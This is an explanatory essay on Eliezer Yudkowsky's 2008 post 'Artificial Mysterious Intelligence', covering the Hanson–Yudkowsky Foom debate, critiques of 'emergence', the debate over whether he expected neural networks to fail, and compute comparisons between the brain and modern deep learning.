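# Yudkowsky's "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" (2008) and the Success of Deep Learning

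## What does "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" argue?

"Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 7 December 2008. Yudkowsky criticises a hope he saw throughout the field, that people could build an intelligent machine without first working out how intelligence works. One of the routes he criticised was to run large artificial neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections. People still argue about the essay because neural networks have since produced the most capable AI systems, and nobody has a full theory of how those systems work.

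### The setting in 2008

In 2008, Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he had cofounded that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to a wiki biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He hoped to design a "Friendly AI" himself, meaning one designed to have goals that are reliably good for people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he had tried to describe the architecture such a system would need. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a book chapter also from 2008, he warned that people are prone to think they understand AI when they do not.

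The post belongs to what is now called the Foom debate, an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson over whether one AI could improve itself very fast and overtake the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts as a book. Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's plan, written the same day as the post, helps explain its tone. As Hanson understood it, Yudkowsky wanted a "theoretically clean" design whose values a builder could predict almost to the standard of a proof, even after the system had become powerful. An opaque system is useless for that purpose, however clever it is, because its builders cannot say how it reaches its outputs.

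An older dispute between symbolic AI and connectionism also forms part of the post's background. Symbolic AI, which Yudkowsky calls by its nickname GOFAI ("Good Old-Fashioned AI"), represents knowledge as explicit symbols and logical rules, while connectionism seeks intelligence in networks of simple units. The two camps differed in habits as much as in theory. Jed_Harris, a commenter on Yudkowsky's posts who had run an AI lab at Intel, recalled that AI researchers in the symbolic era did not learn continuous mathematics and did not want to see it in their papers. When connectionism revived in the 1980s, Harris took it as an example of how to do things differently rather than the one true way.

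The networks were small. *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* describes a typical connectionist model in psychology as having dozens, sometimes hundreds, of units and hundreds or thousands of connections. Their builders mostly trained them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers in the direction that reduces its errors. Today's leading systems use the same method on networks with many layers and very large amounts of data, an approach called deep learning. In 2008, deep learning had not yet produced the results that made it famous. Harris, commenting on the post, thought that serious researchers had moved on from neural networks to statistical learning in general, and that "Neural" in the title of NIPS, a leading conference in the field, was "just a fossil".

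### A conversation with an enthusiast

Yudkowsky opens with a conversation with a man who had no technical training, though he has heard parts of it from professionals too. The man asks whether Yudkowsky is using neural networks, and Yudkowsky says emphatically not. This puzzles the man, who thinks neural networks are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how they do it.

Yudkowsky replies with two separate complaints, and later arguments about the post tend to confuse them. The first is about logic. If someone does not know how a network solves a problem, that is a fact about the person, not the network, so the ignorance cannot be what makes the network work. This is hard to dispute but fairly narrow. An enthusiast could more sensibly mean that training finds solutions its designers could not have written down, and so spares them from having to understand the problem.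 The man comes close to saying so a moment later, when he suggests that intelligence is too difficult for people to understand, so they must find a way to build AI without understanding it.

Yudkowsky grants this possibility for the sake of argument ("even if you could do that") and turns to his other complaint, which is about safety. A builder who does not understand the AI has no grounds for predicting that it will do anything good. For all the builder knows, Yudkowsky says, it might go out and slaughter orphans. Good performance does not answer this complaint, because a network could do every task its makers set it without their being able to predict what it would do in a situation they had not tried.

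The man then falls back on copying the brain neuron by neuron, since humans are the only systems anyone knows to be intelligent. When Yudkowsky asks what is so awful about solving the problem instead, the man is aghast that he wants to understand intelligence. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know everything he needs to, but claims he has learned enough to see what would happen if he tried to build an AI with gaps in his understanding. The man tells him, "You'll never do it," and Yudkowsky calls the exchange a clash of cultures.

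### Five ways around the problem

From the anecdote Yudkowsky moves to a list of proposals for building "true AI" that he expects his readers to have met:

1. Work out how many operations the brain performs each second. Raise enough money for a supercomputer that performs as many floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit in which engineers count computing work, or "compute"), and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it.
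2. Wait for the Internet. The brain is huge and complex, so once the Internet is huge and complex enough, intelligence is bound to emerge from it. Yudkowsky reports that half of his interviewers asked him about this.
3. Program a very large number of common-sense facts into a computer and let it reason about how they relate. With enough knowledge in the machine, intelligence will emerge.
4. Let neuroscience advance until scanning or slicing gives precise knowledge of every area of the brain, then duplicate the brain by duplicating its parts.
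5. Gather a really huge amount of computing power and evolve an AI, because natural selection is the only method known to have produced general intelligence.

Yudkowsky thinks they all let a person believe that AI is within reach "even if you don't understand exactly how intelligence works". He concedes that this belief is "not necessarily false". Copying the brain and simulating evolution "will eventually work", given enough time and resources, although evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon and a simulation of a quintillion planets.

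He gives no verdict on the other three. He does not say that neural networks on a brain-scale computer would fail, or that they might succeed. He had written about neural networks at more length in other posts that autumn. This post soon acquired a blunter reputation than its text supports. *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a page where LessWrong readers revisited the essay, summarizes it as telling anyone who wants "actual progress" that they must truly understand what they are trying to make. The only reply there is "No you don't", followed by the observation that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that beat the alternatives. This is a fair objection to the summary but a weaker one to the post, since Yudkowsky had already granted that a person can build a mind without understanding it.

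Yudkowsky says he objects to such proposals because of what they do to the people who hold them. In his view, whether or not a method would work in principle, people fall into bad habits of thought as soon as they start looking for a way to avoid the mystery. He compares this to imagining oneself hitting the AI problem with "a really big rock". One acquaintance treated money this way, insisting that AI would arrive as soon as somebody was willing to spend a quadrillion dollars and that no smaller sum would do, although nothing connected the money to the result.

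It is less clear how many researchers thought this way. Jed_Harris accepted that people made these arguments and found Yudkowsky's reactions fair, but said that the research community had outgrown most of this "a while back". He said that efforts to encode common sense, such as the long-running Cyc project, had always been a minor part of the field in money and staff, and even more so in results. But Hanson had praised Cyc during the debate, and the day before Yudkowsky's post appeared he had argued that AI "just won't happen without a whole lot of content".

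### Lift, ignorance and alchemy

Yudkowsky answers the man who wants to copy the brain by comparing the problem to building a flying machine. That is hard to do if all you know about flight is that "somehow birds magically fly". A builder needs the concept of aerodynamic lift to see how something could fly without being exactly like a bird. Someone who has only the example of birds cannot tell whether feathers and flapping matter as much as the shape of the wing, so the only safe course is to copy everything.

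The comparison works well as advice to an engineer designing a machine. It does not show that flight requires understanding, because evolution produced birds without any understanding of lift. Yudkowsky allows for this case when he discusses simulated evolution, which he thought could work, though it would proceed blindly and require an absurd amount of computing power.

Yudkowsky argues that people find it natural to give up on understanding intelligence because of the mind projection fallacy, the error of mistaking a feature of one's own mind for a property of the thing one is thinking about. People who don't know how intelligence works experience it as murky and chaotic, and conclude that it is murky and chaotic in itself. They go from "I don't know how this works" to "this is the kind of thing nobody can know", which is a strong claim about the world, with no evidence beyond their own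 confusion. The man in the opening dialogue treats his ignorance as a virtue of the network for the same reason.

Yudkowsky then extends the charge to the AI profession, saying that for decades everyone trying to build real AI had some reason for doing it without understanding intelligence. The New Connectionists spent years criticizing symbolic AI for not being parallel, fuzzy, or emergent enough. Yudkowsky thinks their best objection would have been to ask its proponents to explain, step by step and without citing humans as an example, how logical deductions would add up to intelligence. He says they never asked because they could not have answered the same question about their own networks. He compares such an objection to the Pope attacking Islam on the ground that faith does not justify belief in a deity.

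Yudkowsky is hardest on neural network researchers in this passage, where he accuses them of unjustified confidence. He says the same of the symbolic school, whose promises had failed by then. He argues that, on the evidence they had, they should never have expected their programs to work. His argument allows for a lucky success. If a network had become intelligent the following year, Yudkowsky could still have pointed out that its builders had been unable to explain in advance why it would work. Readers will disagree about whether this makes the argument admirably careful or a little too safe.

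Yudkowsky's last comparison is with alchemy. Stars, chemistry and life were all mysterious once, and people explained them by black-box essences and by similarities between things. He supposes that most alchemists did not feel the lack of chemistry. They memorised libraries of things one could do with acid and complained about how difficult the Philosopher's Stone was. The problem seemed hard to them rather than mysterious. Then scientists achieved insight, "and then things got much easier to do", and people also gained a better idea of what they could and could not do. Yudkowsky expects the same to happen with intelligence. The comparison is somewhat loaded, because alchemy is remembered for failing at its main aim.

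Yudkowsky concludes that hopes without insight tend to be unjustified, since the person who hopes lacks the knowledge that would justify them. He asks researchers to claim only what they can do, not to be omnipotent. He also says that people who find the problem of intelligence frightening underestimate "the interminable hell of not solving it".

### The trouble with "emergence"

Two of the five proposals, the ones about the Internet and the common-sense facts, rely on the word "emerge". Yudkowsky had criticized the use of this word in "The Futility of Emergence", published on 26 August 2007. Emergence means that a whole system has properties its parts do not have. He objected that this definition, taken literally, covers everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash an emergent phenomenon means roughly that it is not a quark.

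Yudkowsky objects to people who offer the noun "emergence" as an explanation and then stop. He accepts the verb, as in "emerges from" or "arises from", when it introduces a model that can be tested. For example, chemistry arises from interactions between atoms, and quantum electrodynamics describes in detail how. His test is to delete the word. If "emergent" is removed from "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing", the listener can predict exactly as much about minds as before. He claims that replacing it with "magical" changes nothing either.

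Some writers did use "emergence" in the way Yudkowsky criticized, though not all. In *Is Emergence Magic?*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter cited an interview with Steven Johnson, who had written a popular book on emergence and called it "something magical that happens in certain systems". Others in the thread objected that Johnson was speaking loosely, and that Yudkowsky had criticized weak versions of the idea without addressing its serious defenders. In an earlier thread, *Seq Rerun The Futility of Emergence*, a reader cited a more scholarly source, the book *Foundations of Neuroeconomics*, for the suggestion that some psychological phenomena may be irreducible in principle to lower-level science because they are "emergent".

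A better reply is that the word can make a real claim, one that deletion would lose. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, concedes that people often use the term without precision and then defines it by levels of description. Emergence is present, on this account, when one can map a detailed description of a system onto a much coarser one, throw away most of the detail, and still predict what the system will do. Temperature is the standard case. A gas of N particles has N separate velocities, and the coarse description replaces them all with a single number:

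T = ⅓ m⟨v²⟩ (1 ± 1/√N)

Here m is the mass of a particle, ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds, and Boltzmann's constant is set to one. The last term gives the size of the fluctuations. A single particle has no temperature. With a hundred particles, the fluctuations are 10%, so temperature is only roughly defined. With 10²³ particles, they are about three parts in a trillion, and we can ignore the individual particles.

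*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes the same idea as "screening off", meaning that once you know the coarse variables, you don't need the microscopic details to predict the system's future. This is why an engineer can build a bridge without quantum mechanics. A claim of emergence in this sense is false if the only way to predict the system is to follow every part of it. "Intelligence emerges from neurons" would then mean that some description coarser than neurons predicts what a mind will do, and removing the word "emerges" would remove that claim.

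This defends the word "emergence", but it does little to support the two proposals. Someone who says that intelligence will emerge from the Internet has offered no coarse description and no map to it from the behaviour of computers and cables. Size alone doesn't produce emergence either, as Rizi's example of a fridge magnet shows. Below about 450°C, the magnet's electron spins line up and it is magnetic. Above that temperature the magnetism disappears, although the magnet contains the same atoms in the same number. Emergence depends on how the parts interact and under what conditions, and Yudkowsky's complaint was that nobody would specify either.

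The word "emergence" has since gained a narrower use in research on language models, the neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. An "emergent ability" there is a skill that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition, which a model with 6 billion adjustable numbers got right 1% of the time, compared with 8% for a model with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Later work found that some of these jumps become gradual improvements when success is measured on a finer scale, though other researchers doubt that this holds in general. Krakauer and colleagues instead object that a jump in a score, however sudden, is no evidence of a new and simpler level of description inside the network. They think that plain words such as "learning" and "compression" cover most of what people call emergent in these models.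 They believe in emergence, but their view of this usage is quite close to Yudkowsky's.

### Hanson's objection

In a comment under the post, Hanson questioned its main assumption. He wrote that insight is powerful but should not be overrated, because some systems are simply "a mass of details", and mastering them means mastering the details. If intelligence is such a system, there is no equivalent of lift or the atom to discover. Hanson added that anyone counting on future insights should ask how often they occur and how many AI would need. He thought the record so far "doesn't look especially encouraging".

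Hanson quantified the worry in a post of his own that day. If researchers found twenty deep insights that each made a system twice as effective, together they would multiply its power by about a million, which he still considered nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world. In actual AI research, he saw "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts", in systems that had far too little content.

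Yudkowsky replied briefly in the comments that he wanted to consider two questions separately, first whether compact insights into intelligence exist, and then whether people are likely to obtain them in a reasonable time and how large a group that would take. His reply settled neither question, and he seems to have felt this. In the next day's post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky also reprint, he describes exhausting himself on a walk by asking why he believed what he did about how much of AI "compresses to large insights" and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty". He gives no figure for either, but he guesses that his underlying disagreement with Hanson is about looking inside agents. Hanson's forecasts are full of agents that nobody ever looks inside, he says, whereas "in my world, you look inside the black box".

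## Did the post predict that neural networks would fail?

Yudkowsky gives no verdict on neural networks in the post, but he probably doubted that they would lead to general intelligence. Other posts he wrote around that time are better evidence of this. Bouchard (2023), in *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?*, asked LessWrong readers when and why his view had become more favourable. One reader wondered whether he had only criticised the way people advertised networks. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for an essay on scaling up neural networks, replied that Yudkowsky had never denied they could work. Others think this is far too generous to him.

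### The case that he expected failure

The only approaches Yudkowsky conceded would eventually succeed were copying the brain and simulating evolution, so readers will naturally conclude that he doubted neural networks. His scorn for people who want to hit the problem with a big rock also suggests doubt. Sympathetic readers also took the post as a warning about failure. The summary in *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* calls building an intelligence without understanding it "a common failure mode".

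His other posts are harsher. In "The Outside the Box Box" (12 October 2007), Yudkowsky complains that people who try to be original all choose the same ready-made idea. He says that in AI, everyone outside the field chooses neural networks, "which work just like the human brain". The idea had been around for three decades, and he adds, "Still no general intelligence." He compares its admirers to ageing hippies.

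The strongest evidence that Yudkowsky expected neural networks to fail is in "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes" (2008). He uses the phrase "science by voodoo doll" for copying one surface feature of the brain and expecting the rest to follow. He says one might as well build a computer in the shape of a little person and hope it gets up and walks as build a neural network and expect it to think, "Not unless the neural network is ..." as human brains are to one another. Taken literally, this sets a condition that no modern network comes close to meeting. When one critic applied the same reasoning to flight, it implied that a flying machine must resemble a bird as closely as birds resemble each other, which is false.

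In *Failure by Analogy*, from November 2008, Yudkowsky asks why anyone would compare a neural network to a human brain rather than an earthworm's. He says the network and the human brain share only "the spiderwebby look". He suggests that brains may perform well because of the selection pressure that shaped them, and that neurons may just be the poor material evolution had available. He also imagines an enthusiast who, when asked, cannot justify a figure of 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second without mentioning the brain.

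A day earlier, in "Logical or Connectionist AI?", Yudkowsky had written that networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years. In the comments, he said "I'm no fan of neurons" and that this might be clearer from his other posts.

Critics see this as a serious mistake by someone who claimed expertise in intelligence. It looks worse because the people he mocked had a point. If a network is something like a brain, one might expect it to have human-like abilities once it is roughly the size of a human brain. One commenter thinks this common view has aged quite well.

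### The case that he attacked a bad argument

Defenders of Yudkowsky say that he was criticizing the inference from "it resembles a brain" to "it will think", and that he took no position on whether neural networks would succeed. Someone can believe that large networks will one day think and also believe that nearly everyone who agrees is reasoning badly.

This fits "Logical or Connectionist AI?" very well. Yudkowsky put "failing" in quotation marks, defined it as "not yet succeeding", and said he didn't think the bare fact supported any particular conclusion. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, reposted a summary that describes logical and connectionist AI as just two designs out of many. In the original post, Yudkowsky explains in some detail how neural networks learn and says they involve much deeper mathematics than symbolic systems do ("Newton versus Aristotle").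 He objects to marketing neural networks as a revolt against logic and counting every failure of symbolic AI in their favour.

In the same post, Yudkowsky flatly predicts that GOFAI systems, the rivals to neural networks, "will not yield general intelligence", even on a computer the size of the Moon. So he was willing to publicly dismiss an approach when he felt sure, and he did not do so for neural networks a few paragraphs later. This seems to be the best evidence that he was withholding a verdict on them.

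Yudkowsky also describes a neural network that he admired. It controlled a robot he saw at a neuroscience seminar, which started out walking and learned to run in about a minute. The network had some twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation, and its builders "knew how that network worked". The example shows that he had no objection to neurons as such and, if anything, confirms that he liked networks when people understood them. It is little evidence that he was open to the networks that later succeeded, which have vast numbers of connections and no individually chosen equation for each unit.

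Yudkowsky did not think builders had to understand everything, though. At a conference, someone had told him that Google's Arabic translator was a triumph for unplanned AI because nobody on the team spoke Arabic. He replied that, as far as he knew, the team was using well-understood algorithms. He compared their not speaking Arabic to the poor chess of the people who programmed Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion, and said it mattered no more.

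His replies at the time also support the defence. When commenters on "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes" accused him of attacking a straw man, he named Artificial Development, a project that had raised millions of dollars, and said that "neurovoodoo" had been popular in the 1980s. He then told one of them that he had "nothing but respect" for researchers who understood that gradient descent was "not magic" and was good for some things but not others. The troublesome "not unless" sentence is also consistent with the defence if the condition applies to what one may *expect* from resemblance alone and not to what is possible. The grammar allows this reading, but most people would not read the sentence that way the first time.

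Two days after "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", Yudkowsky described his approach to forecasting in "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc." He tries to ask whether a possibility "is allowed to happen" rather than "What will happen?", and he thinks that very few outcomes should seem forced. To gauge how strongly he believes a prediction, he asks himself how worried he is about having to write an excuse later. He also asks how indignant he would feel if nature replied "So what?" to his argument. His attack on the argument from resemblance passes these tests easily, because the success of neural networks does not make that argument valid.

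Some readers find that a little too convenient. One critic complained that Yudkowsky often prefers qualitative commentary to clear forecasts, which lets his admirers later find a sense in which he was right. The critic compared this to defending early COVID-19 advice that masks don't work by pointing out that cloth masks are poor and people wear them badly. Readers still took away the wrong message about masks. The comparison is fair as a judgement of what the posts conveyed, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky predicted what they implied.

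Another commenter suggested that Yudkowsky meant only networks that run a fixed algorithm, not networks that learn new algorithms through training. This is hard to believe, because only three weeks earlier he had explained backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust each connection during training.

### Gwern's reading: unsafe, and sooner than he thought

Gwern thinks Yudkowsky's main objection was about safety. On this view, Yudkowsky saw neural networks as black boxes that would be extremely hard to make safe enough to trust with great power, compared with systems designed from the start to be open to mathematical analysis. His mistake was about timing, and Gwern and nearly everyone else on LessWrong who looked at networks then made it too.

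The best support for this comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He writes there that "neural networks are opaque", that the user has no idea how the network makes its decisions, and that nobody can easily change this. He adds that the people who developed neural networks were not thinking about the long-term problems of Friendly AI. He also complains that evolutionary programming produces code that does what you asked under the conditions you tested but may do something else as well.

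Yudkowsky says these techniques have "grown in power with the slow tweaking of decades" and discusses them among the most powerful that AI has. In his "nightmare scenario", mature, public techniques can be combined to produce non-Friendly AI, but building a Friendly one would require redoing thirty years of work from scratch. He compares this to the Y2K problem, the expensive repair of old software that had not been written to handle the year 2000. He would have had little reason to worry about this if he had thought networks were a dead end.

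Safety was probably not Yudkowsky's main objection. He raises it in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", but not in "The Outside the Box Box", "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes" or "Failure by Analogy", where he complains that the reasoning is bad and produces no results. In "Logical or Connectionist AI?" he calls a neural network "more analyzable" than a symbolic system, because it does more of its own work on a chip where he can look at it, while the symbolic system relies on whatever its human operators had in mind when they typed in the facts. A network could be easier to analyse than a bad expert system and still be far too opaque to trust, but this would be an odd thing to write if opacity were his main concern.

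The claim about timing also needs care, because Yudkowsky gave no date for neural networks and wasn't confident that AI in general was far off. In "Logical or Connectionist AI?" he ridicules people who say that AI is 30 years away and so nobody needs to work on Friendliness yet. If he thought AI might arrive fairly soon but that networks were a long way from producing it, he expected something else to produce it first. In that case, Gwern's reading is fairly close to the claim that he expected networks to fail, at least as the route to the first general intelligence.

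The mistake was common at the time. Gwern recalls that networks were "astonishingly unimpressive" in 2008, when even Jürgen Schmidhuber, a leading promoter, had little better to show than a win in a handwritten-digit contest. Gwern says only Shane Legg, who later cofounded DeepMind, got both the prospects and the timing right, and that even Legg relied partly on neuroscience that turned out not to matter much.

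There were other signs. One commenter pointed to a 2007 talk at Google by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton had trained a network to compress images of handwritten characters through a stack of shrinking layers, down to a few dozen units, and then reconstruct them. This needed no labels, so he could train on a great deal of data. A small second network then learned to match the compressed versions to characters. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had also predicted human-equivalent machines in about 40 years, based on growth in computing power, and that date looks much more plausible now than it did in 2008.

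### Turner's test

Alex Turner, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, proposed a way to settle what Yudkowsky expected. Take each quotation and ask how likely he would have been to write it if he expected neural networks to work, and how likely if he didn't. In the usual notation, each quotation *q* changes the odds like this:

odds after reading *q* = odds before × P(*q* | he expected failure) / P(*q* | he expected success)

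Turner applied this to the joke about three decades without general intelligence, "I'm no fan of neurons", the passage in which "nothing happens", and the comparison with an earthworm. It is easier to imagine a doubter writing these than someone who expected networks to succeed. Someone who expected success might attack the argument from resemblance, but would be unlikely to joke about thirty years of failure or wonder whether neurons had anything to do with how well brains perform.

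Suppose, for illustration, that someone who doubted neural networks was four times as likely to write each of the four passages as someone who expected them to succeed. If the passages were independent, together they would multiply the odds that Yudkowsky was a doubter by 4⁴, or 256. But most of them repeat one complaint about resemblance, and anyone who had written one was likely to write another, so the true factor would be somewhere between 4 and 256. Even at the low end, this is decent evidence against the idea that Yudkowsky foresaw the success of neural networks, and almost nobody in 2008 did.

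The test is much less useful for telling a doubter from someone with no firm view. A person who was undecided about networks but annoyed by their fans could have written nearly all of this. "I'm no fan of neurons" does suggest some doubt. A defender pointed out that Yudkowsky was replying to a commenter who had accused him of falling for connectionist propaganda, and who used the name of Marvin Minsky, a famous critic of early networks. Turner answered that Yudkowsky had referred to his other posts, so the attitude was not confined to that exchange. But Yudkowsky also said that 30 years without success did not justify any conclusion, which a confident doubter would be unlikely to volunteer.

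The defender had claimed only that the networks of the 1970s and 2007 gave no reason to expect deep learning's success without further advances, not that Yudkowsky foresaw that success. Turner found this true but uninteresting, since even enthusiasts didn't expect general intelligence from experiments that had already failed to produce it. Turner cared about whether the line of research was promising. The defender accepted that the posts were evidence against Yudkowsky's "research taste" about what would work, though not necessarily about what people could make safe. The defender added that if the fashionable idea in 2007 had been "we need faster computers", it would have looked pretty good.

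### Could he have known and kept quiet?

The same defender also suggested that if Yudkowsky had seen the potential of modern networks, he would probably have kept it out of his public writing, because he thought such systems would be hard to make safe. If so, his public doubts would be weak evidence of his private beliefs.

Turner had two replies to the theory that Yudkowsky only pretended to expect little from neural networks. Pretending would have been dishonest. It would also have been a poor way to keep a secret, since the sensible way to handle a dangerous idea is not to mention it, and Yudkowsky brought up neural networks repeatedly. The 2008 chapter makes the theory even harder to believe, because someone trying to hide the promise of neural networks would not publish a warning that powerful, opaque techniques might combine into a dangerous AI.

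Turner also said that Yudkowsky could have recorded his prediction without revealing it, by publishing only its hash, a short string of characters computed from the text. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but the author can later reveal the text and show that it matches. Turner argued that if such a record would have raised our opinion of Yudkowsky's foresight, its absence must lower that opinion, or we would be counting evidence only when it favored him.

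This is correct, but the effect can be small. If there was a 10% chance that he privately expected success, and a 20% chance that he would have published a hash in that case, finding no hash lowers the 10% only to about 8%. The defender argued that real people can't register everything they believe, and so preferred to take credit away from people who had made wrong predictions but not from those who had made none. Even under that rule, an unrecorded prediction earns no credit.

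## Did building capable AI require a theory of intelligence?

Nobody had a theory of intelligence when neural networks overtook other kinds of AI, and nobody has one now. To that extent, events have contradicted Yudkowsky. But the people who built these systems understood some of what they were doing, and how much of his argument still holds depends on what they knew and what problems their ignorance caused.

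### From AlexNet to Navier–Stokes

Most researchers in the field changed their minds in 2012, four years after the post. In a contest called ImageNet, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet, a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for its nearest rival. The year before, the winning error rate had fallen by less than three percentage points.

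AlexNet's makers trained it by gradient descent, a decades-old method. 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer who scored the Foom debate in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), thinks their most important step was writing its code to run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. This let them train a much bigger network in only a week.

In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. For each word in a text, a transformer calculates how much weight to give the other words and blends in information from them accordingly. During training it handles all the words at once, so it makes good use of GPUs.

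Jared Kaplan and colleagues then measured what extra compute buys. In 2020 they reported that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls along a smooth curve:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute used in training. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%, if the network and its training data grow too. Nobody derived this curve from a theory of intelligence, but companies could use it to predict roughly what their money would buy. Yudkowsky's acquaintance could not have made such a prediction for the quadrillion dollars.

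By September 2026, trained networks could do original mathematics at the highest level. About 10,000 AI agents from OpenAI, working for 88 hours, proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that the proof-checking program Lean verified the argument. Credit is disputed, partly because two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the smooth-forcing approach. Even so, the result is far from "still no general intelligence", and developers achieved it without first working out what intelligence is.

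### A brain's worth of computing

Of the five proposals, running neural networks on a brain-speed supercomputer comes closest to what happened. A common estimate of the brain's speed is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer reached that speed in 2008, so if the proposal's backers were right, the hardware for a mind already existed when Yudkowsky wrote.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, shows how far off they were. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that its training took 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that is

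2.1×10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 2.1×10¹⁰ seconds

or about 665 years. The answer depends heavily on the estimate of the brain. Hans Moravec put its rate at only 10¹³ operations per second, which makes the wait 67,000 years. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's figure of 2×10¹⁶ cuts it to 33 years, still rather long for a venture capitalist.

Leaked data suggest that OpenAI finished in 90 to 100 days by using about 25,000 GPUs, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* from the AI news site Transformer. That works out at roughly 2,500 times Roadrunner's speed. Later training runs have been larger. The largest known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a brain-speed computer almost 16,000 years.

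Hardware equal to the brain was therefore not enough with the methods of 2008, but fairly simple methods worked with far more compute. A shortage of compute can't be the whole explanation, though. Training AlexNet took about a week on two graphics cards, and in theory Roadrunner could have done it in about half an hour. The main things researchers in 2008 lacked for that first success were a large set of labelled photographs and some tricks for training deep networks.

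Yudkowsky was wrong in the other direction. Five days before the post, in a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he wrote that Moravec had probably overestimated the computing power a mind needs. He suspected that an ordinary desktop of the day, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996", could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human's. He reasoned that evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly and that neurons, which manage only about 100 steps a second, must do a lot of wasted work. He called this a rough guess with "no real numbers behind it".

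Running a mind takes much less compute than training one, so the compute used to train GPT-4 does not refute Yudkowsky's guess. A language model performs about two operations per connection for each word or piece of a word it produces. A small model with 8 billion connections therefore needs about 16 billion operations for each one, which a good desktop from 2008 could do in about a second. Models of that size can hold a conversation and write simple programs. Nobody has shown that one can match a person at everything, but the guess looks less absurd than it did when AI companies began filling warehouses with chips. It is still a poor guide to how anyone would create such a mind, since training even the small model takes a data centre.

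In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky returned to the subject with imaginary arguments against people who forecast AI from the brain's computing power. He says the date of AI's arrival depends on how fast computers improve, how fast knowledge of AI improves, and how much compute a builder needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the growth in computing power, and his forecast of human-level AI in about 2010 failed. Yudkowsky also points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers and brains use energy differently, and he thinks they use computation just as differently.

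This is a good argument against a precise date, but calling the comparison useless may go too far. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years performs about 10²⁴ operations. Training GPT-4 took about 22 times as many, and training Grok 4 took about 530 times as many. Those gaps are large, but a forecaster who had started from a human lifetime of computation and allowed a factor of 100 to 1,000 for inefficiency would have had a fair idea of the scale of computers to watch for.

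Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. According to *Biological Anchors*, a blog post about the dispute, the report gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI sooner. A later post on the same blog, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with getting scaling right but says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Yudkowsky was right to distrust the date, but Cotra better understood what would drive progress.

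### The Internet, the facts, the brain and evolution

The Internet has become huge and complex, and no intelligence has emerged from it. But AI companies train their models on text from it, and without that text the models would have learned very little. Someone who told an interviewer in 2008 that AI would come from the Internet was right in a loose sense.

The resemblance is limited. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, in which many simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system extracts structure from a complex environment. The people Yudkowsky was mocking expected knowledge-out emergence. They thought a mind would form in the network of computers once it was big enough. Language models are an example of knowledge-in emergence because they learn from what people wrote. A company could copy that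 text onto disks, disconnect from the network and train the same model.

The plan to program in common-sense facts has a stronger claim to being partly right, because developers now train their models on a large share of everything people have written. 1a3orn notes that the paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, lists more authors for its section on data (18) than for its section on architecture.

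But the plan's supporters expected to write the facts down as logical statements. The Cyc project did this for decades and claims to have 25 million such statements. Yudkowsky dismissed nearly all of it as bogus. He suggested replacing every English name in an AI with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but he thought Cyc would turn out to contain a little knowledge of numbers and logic and none of the real world. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, and thought programmers would have to enter facts by hand until a system had enough knowledge to read for itself. Language models learned to read without this help. 1a3orn judges that Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc.

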